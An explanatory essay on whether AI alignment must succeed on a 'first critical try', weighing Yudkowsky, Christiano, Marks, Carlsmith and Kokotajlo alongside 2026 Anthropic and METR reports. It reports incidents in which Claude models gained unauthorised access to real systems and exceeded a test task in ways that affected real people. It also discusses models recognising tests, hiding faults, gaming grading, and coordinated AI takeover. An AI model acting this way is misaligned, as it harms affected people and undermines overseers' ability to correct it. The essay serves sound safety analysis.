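The 2026 essay uses three historical failures to answer people who think they have found a way around the problem.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had expected to need repairs and built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. An AI developer that plans to fix problems by retraining a model or shutting it down faces the same danger if the problem interferes with retraining or shutdown.

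NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics almost exactly, and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. But no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

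France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. The forts were meant to hold off a sudden German attack while the French army moved into position. French commanders defended the Ardennes forest more lightly because they expected an invader to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it. In May 1940 the German army came through the forest faster than the French had planned for, and France fell within weeks. French soldiers could lose a skirmish and learn from it, but the country had only one chance to build the right defences and no time to rebuild the line once the Germans attacked.

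These cases show that remote repair, careful testing and past experience can all fail. But Yudkowsky picked them because they failed, so they don't show how often a well-prepared first attempt succeeds. Viking 1 was itself NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it landed safely in 1976. Yudkowsky answers that AI developers are far less prepared than NASA was, because they understand so little of what happens inside their models. He is right about the difference in understanding, which makes the Mars Observer his best example. NASA lost it despite knowing much more about spacecraft than anyone knows about AI.

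### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, answered *AGI Ruin* within weeks. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejected that second claim and expected ordinary research, with plenty of trial and error, to teach people a lot.

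Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student, argued that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it. If so, developers will catch some of the early attempts and can work on a remedy while the stakes are still low.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that a critical try need not be likely to fail. Someone who sips from a newly opened bottle of water is making a critical try of a sort, because if the water contains a deadly poison, they won't learn from the mistake. They drink it anyway because poison is extremely unlikely. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument are therefore alarming only if there is some reason to think that failure is reasonably likely.

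People also sometimes get a difficult thing right the first time, and Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing. They usually do so by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew their landing craft to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back.

Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that nobody can rehearse like this with AI, and he thinks this claim needs its own argument. One possible argument is that an AI might work against the rehearsal. The Moon's gravity was the same for Apollo 10 as for Apollo 11, but an AI may behave differently when it recognises a rehearsal.

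### Four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage

Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. He ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. He distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower people | How avoidable it is, in Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system, without help from any other | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each system |
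| Coordination | Several AI systems that are able to act together | Harder to avoid, though people could delay it by relying less on AI for defence and by preventing AI systems from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several AI systems that seek power separately within a short period | Harder still, because it can happen even if the systems cannot coordinate |
| Long-term correlation | Several AI systems that seek power separately over a long period | Easier to avoid than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

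Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let any single AI system become able to take over alone. But the obvious defence against a very capable AI is another capable AI. For example, a company may need an AI security system to keep out an AI hacker. As people hand more of their defences to AI, the defending systems may become able to take over together, even if no single one could. If many of them are copies of one model, they may also share a flaw that makes them fail together.

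People can also defend themselves by using tools that do not pursue goals of their own, relying on software whose properties they can verify, and restricting the channels AI systems use to communicate. Carlsmith expects these measures to be hardest to maintain against highly superintelligent systems whose interactions people can't follow.

AI systems might also seek power at about the same time without coordinating. A war could give many of them an opportunity at once, or one system's attempt could encourage others to join in. People are much more likely to have dealt with one escape before the next begins if the two are six months apart than if they are days apart.

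This makes the critical-try argument less absolute. Society can reduce both the number of critical tries and the chance of failing one. But Carlsmith thinks that if AI development continues unabated, some group of AI systems will probably eventually gain a coordination advantage.

### Learning something and learning enough

In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky says that opponents keep misunderstanding the argument. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, offered old quotations from Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and another researcher as examples. Other readers thought the quotations were mostly reasonable, and the exchange that followed made the disagreement much clearer.

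Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn something from weaker AI but doubts that they can learn enough. One reader compared the disagreement to an argument about rent. Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent, and Bob explains that selling paintings brings in money, which doesn't answer her question.

Marks replied that he understood this and still disagreed. In his view, each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and work with weaker AI can change that chance substantially. The effect depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks complained that Yudkowsky often explains how such work could fail but seldom engages with the best reasons to expect it to help.

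Suppose that work on weaker AI would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 40%. Marks would be right that the work mattered enormously, and Yudkowsky would also be right that it was not enough. We can't get the real numbers from the Mars Observer story or from Marks's list of factors.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, made the most useful attempt to say what counts as a "first" try. He treats it as a matter of degree. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is very much a first try, while sending different astronauts to a space station in an exact copy of a capsule that has already made ten successful trips is hardly one.

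Kokotajlo expects AI to be near the rocket's end of the scale, for three main reasons. Developers combine many small changes in each new model. A capable model may be able to tell a test from real control of a research programme. And a large group of AI systems doing research would encounter arguments and ideas that had not come up in testing, and these might change their goals.

He also expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI may help to build the next. With only one such try, and the usual amount of human optimism, he would put the chance of success at about two in three. With two independent tries, the chance that both succeed is

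2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44%

If each try has a two in three chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of getting through three is about 30%. If a single unknown fact about AI decided all the tries, the chance of getting through all of them would still be two in three. Success on the first might also teach people, or the AI systems helping them, how to handle the second.

Kokotajlo is more pessimistic than this because companies are competing and the models are poorly understood. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies race each other through this period, but his overall estimate of the chance of disaster is lower because governments might agree on good rules. He acknowledges that these are rough guesses. His remedies are more useful than the estimates. He suggests that developers can make the first critical try less of a first by running realistic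 tests that models do not recognise as tests, and less critical through monitoring and layers of protection that limit the damage.

### The case that society will have time

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea of a sudden decisive moment. They separate the invention of better AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations slowly change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers.

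Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators and customers demand evidence. An AI system would have to perform well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and one that badly misread its instructions would fail early. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem to work on before and during use. The slow spread of AI would give society time to build the resilience that Wildavsky favoured.

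Waymo's history fits this account well. Seventeen years after Google's first test drives, California still barred the cars from freeways, despite their good record on city streets.

AI has spread much faster inside the companies that make it, where no regulator has to approve the change and nobody has to redesign a factory. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records an exchange in which a critic faulted the company for this and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as ordinary business.

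Capabilities have advanced quickly too. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that AI agents can recreate some complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take a person weeks (METR, 2026).

It is harder to tell how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

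Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about hospitals, courts and roads, where AI spreads slowly enough for people to respond. Their argument is much weaker for dangers that begin inside an AI company, because a model could escape a test or sabotage the research that produces its successor without first spreading through the economy.

### Whether progress comes in small steps

If AI improves gradually, each new model resembles one that people have already studied. Evaluators can check whether this holds by using earlier models to forecast a new model's abilities before testing it. A long run of accurate forecasts would support Christiano and Marks, while a model far more capable than forecast would support Yudkowsky.

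METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The results were consistent with an advance roughly in line with the existing trend. But the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do, so METR relied partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

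An earlier step, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, seems to have been larger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judged it to be worth several release cycles. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that companies should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up.

Gradual progress is not enough for safety, though, because people also have to know how close they are to the limit. An engineer who adds weight to a bridge one kilogram at a time can still make it collapse. With AI, judging how close the limit is has already proved difficult. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI could soon automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's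 models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Even with access to extensive private data, METR could not be sure. Carlsmith similarly points out that people may not recognise a critical try at the time.

### Whether lessons carry over

Several accidents in 2026 provide some evidence about whether lessons from one model apply to another. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The same outside company had built all four tests.

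The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5. It deliberately gave the model internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In all these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

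Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in its published accounts of previous models.

This supports both sides. The faults had appeared earlier, as Christiano and Marks would expect, so researchers had a chance to study them before anything worse happened. But knowing about the faults had not enabled Anthropic to remove them, so even a lesson that applies fully to the next model can leave developers not knowing how to fix the problem.

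Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier models as part of its argument that the current ones are safe. It claims that this experience makes severe, hidden misalignment throughout the current models' behaviour unlikely, but lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Developers could test more directly whether fixes carry over to stronger models by recording, before they train a new model, how well they expect each existing fix to work in it. If fixes worked as predicted through several large jumps in capability, that would be good evidence for Marks's view. Predictions that were repeatedly wrong, especially for the most capable models, would be evidence for Yudkowsky's. Even if every prediction were right, this would not test the step from a model that could not take over to one that could, but it would make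 a sudden failure at that step less plausible.

### Whether a model could hide its faults

Marks hopes to catch clumsy deception early, but that depends on models attempting deception while they are still bad at it. A model that understood its situation might instead behave well until it could deceive people successfully. METR charts incidents by how far the AI knowingly exceeded the user's limits and how deceptive it was. If recorded incidents became rarer and milder, it could be hard to tell whether models had become more trustworthy or better at avoiding detection.

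Researchers can help to separate these explanations by planting faults. One team trains a model to have a secret flaw, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. If the investigators nearly always succeed, even as the models become more capable, then finding no flaw in an ordinary model is evidence that it has none. That evidence is very weak if they often fail. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops during training, so success would be weaker evidence that the investigators' methods work than failure would be that they don't. Anthropic uses experience with deliberately harmful training in its safety argument, but claims only that this experience makes severe hidden misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

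Researchers can also study a model's internal workings. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay placed much of their remaining hope in this research, because finding a fault early enough turns a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another replied that a company that found such a fault would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up. Better detection would not answer this objection, which is about how companies behave, but clear evidence of a hidden fault might make it easier for a government to step in.

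METR's review of Anthropic's August report shows how weak the current evidence is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

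The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions.

The reason METR gave matters more than its conclusion. If a model is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its good record gives little assurance about a successor that could cause one. The record would be much better evidence if the model were safe because developers understood and controlled its goals. METR's judgement is therefore reassuring about July 2026 but barely weakens step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument.

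Christiano, one of the best-known defenders of learning by trial and error, has also become publicly alarmed. In November 2026, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. This is consistent with his 2022 reply, in which he said that people could learn a lot from experiments but not that they would learn it in time. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to do this may also look better than it is in experiments meant to reveal its faults.

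### Whether people can correct faults fast enough

Even if every fault is visible and every lesson carries over, developers still need time to use what they learn. Whether they have enough depends on how quickly they can find, fix and recheck a fault, and how soon a much stronger model arrives.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit serious sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in use for weeks without major incidents. But in January an early version of the model had gained access to a real system during one of the misconfigured tests, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. The incident does not contradict METR's statement, because it happened in a test and not in public use, but it shows that a serious event can go undiscovered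 for about seven months. Anthropic had already developed both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 by the time it found the incident.

Anthropic had missed the January incident because it was not among the roughly 141,000 test transcripts covered by the company's first search. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, which is more than a human team could have read. AI can therefore speed up correction as well as development, although a model that checks other versions of itself may share their blind spots.

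Anthropic responded faster to incidents it knew about. It announced the first three on 30 July, described changes to its security and training a month later, and published a detailed analysis on 9 September, 41 days after the announcement. It published its analysis of the British incident 80 days after the institute reported the incident.

These dates help in judging a proposal from November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but had already written in June that measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips were not enough.

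*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the waiting period as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Slowing that step makes sense. A fault in a model that only answers questions may harm its users, but a model that designs its successor could pass its faults on to every later generation.

A 60-day wait would have left time for Anthropic's 41-day analysis, and a 90-day wait would have covered the 80-day one too. But even 90 days would have been much too short for Anthropic to discover the January incident at the speed it was then working. Evaluators could learn a good deal in two or three months if they search all the records, try to find planted faults, and compare the model's behaviour with forecasts, but the company will probably learn little if it simply delays the next project.

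A waiting period of fixed length is also a poor fit for a risk that nobody can yet measure. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit changes as evidence arrives, and the length of a waiting period could too. The period would end only once the model had passed checks that the company and regulator had agreed on beforehand. The checks would have to get stricter as models became more capable, since limited capability would no longer be a reason for confidence.

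Any such rule would need support beyond the company proposing it, because a company that waited alone could lose its lead to a less careful one, which might then make the first critical try. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic.
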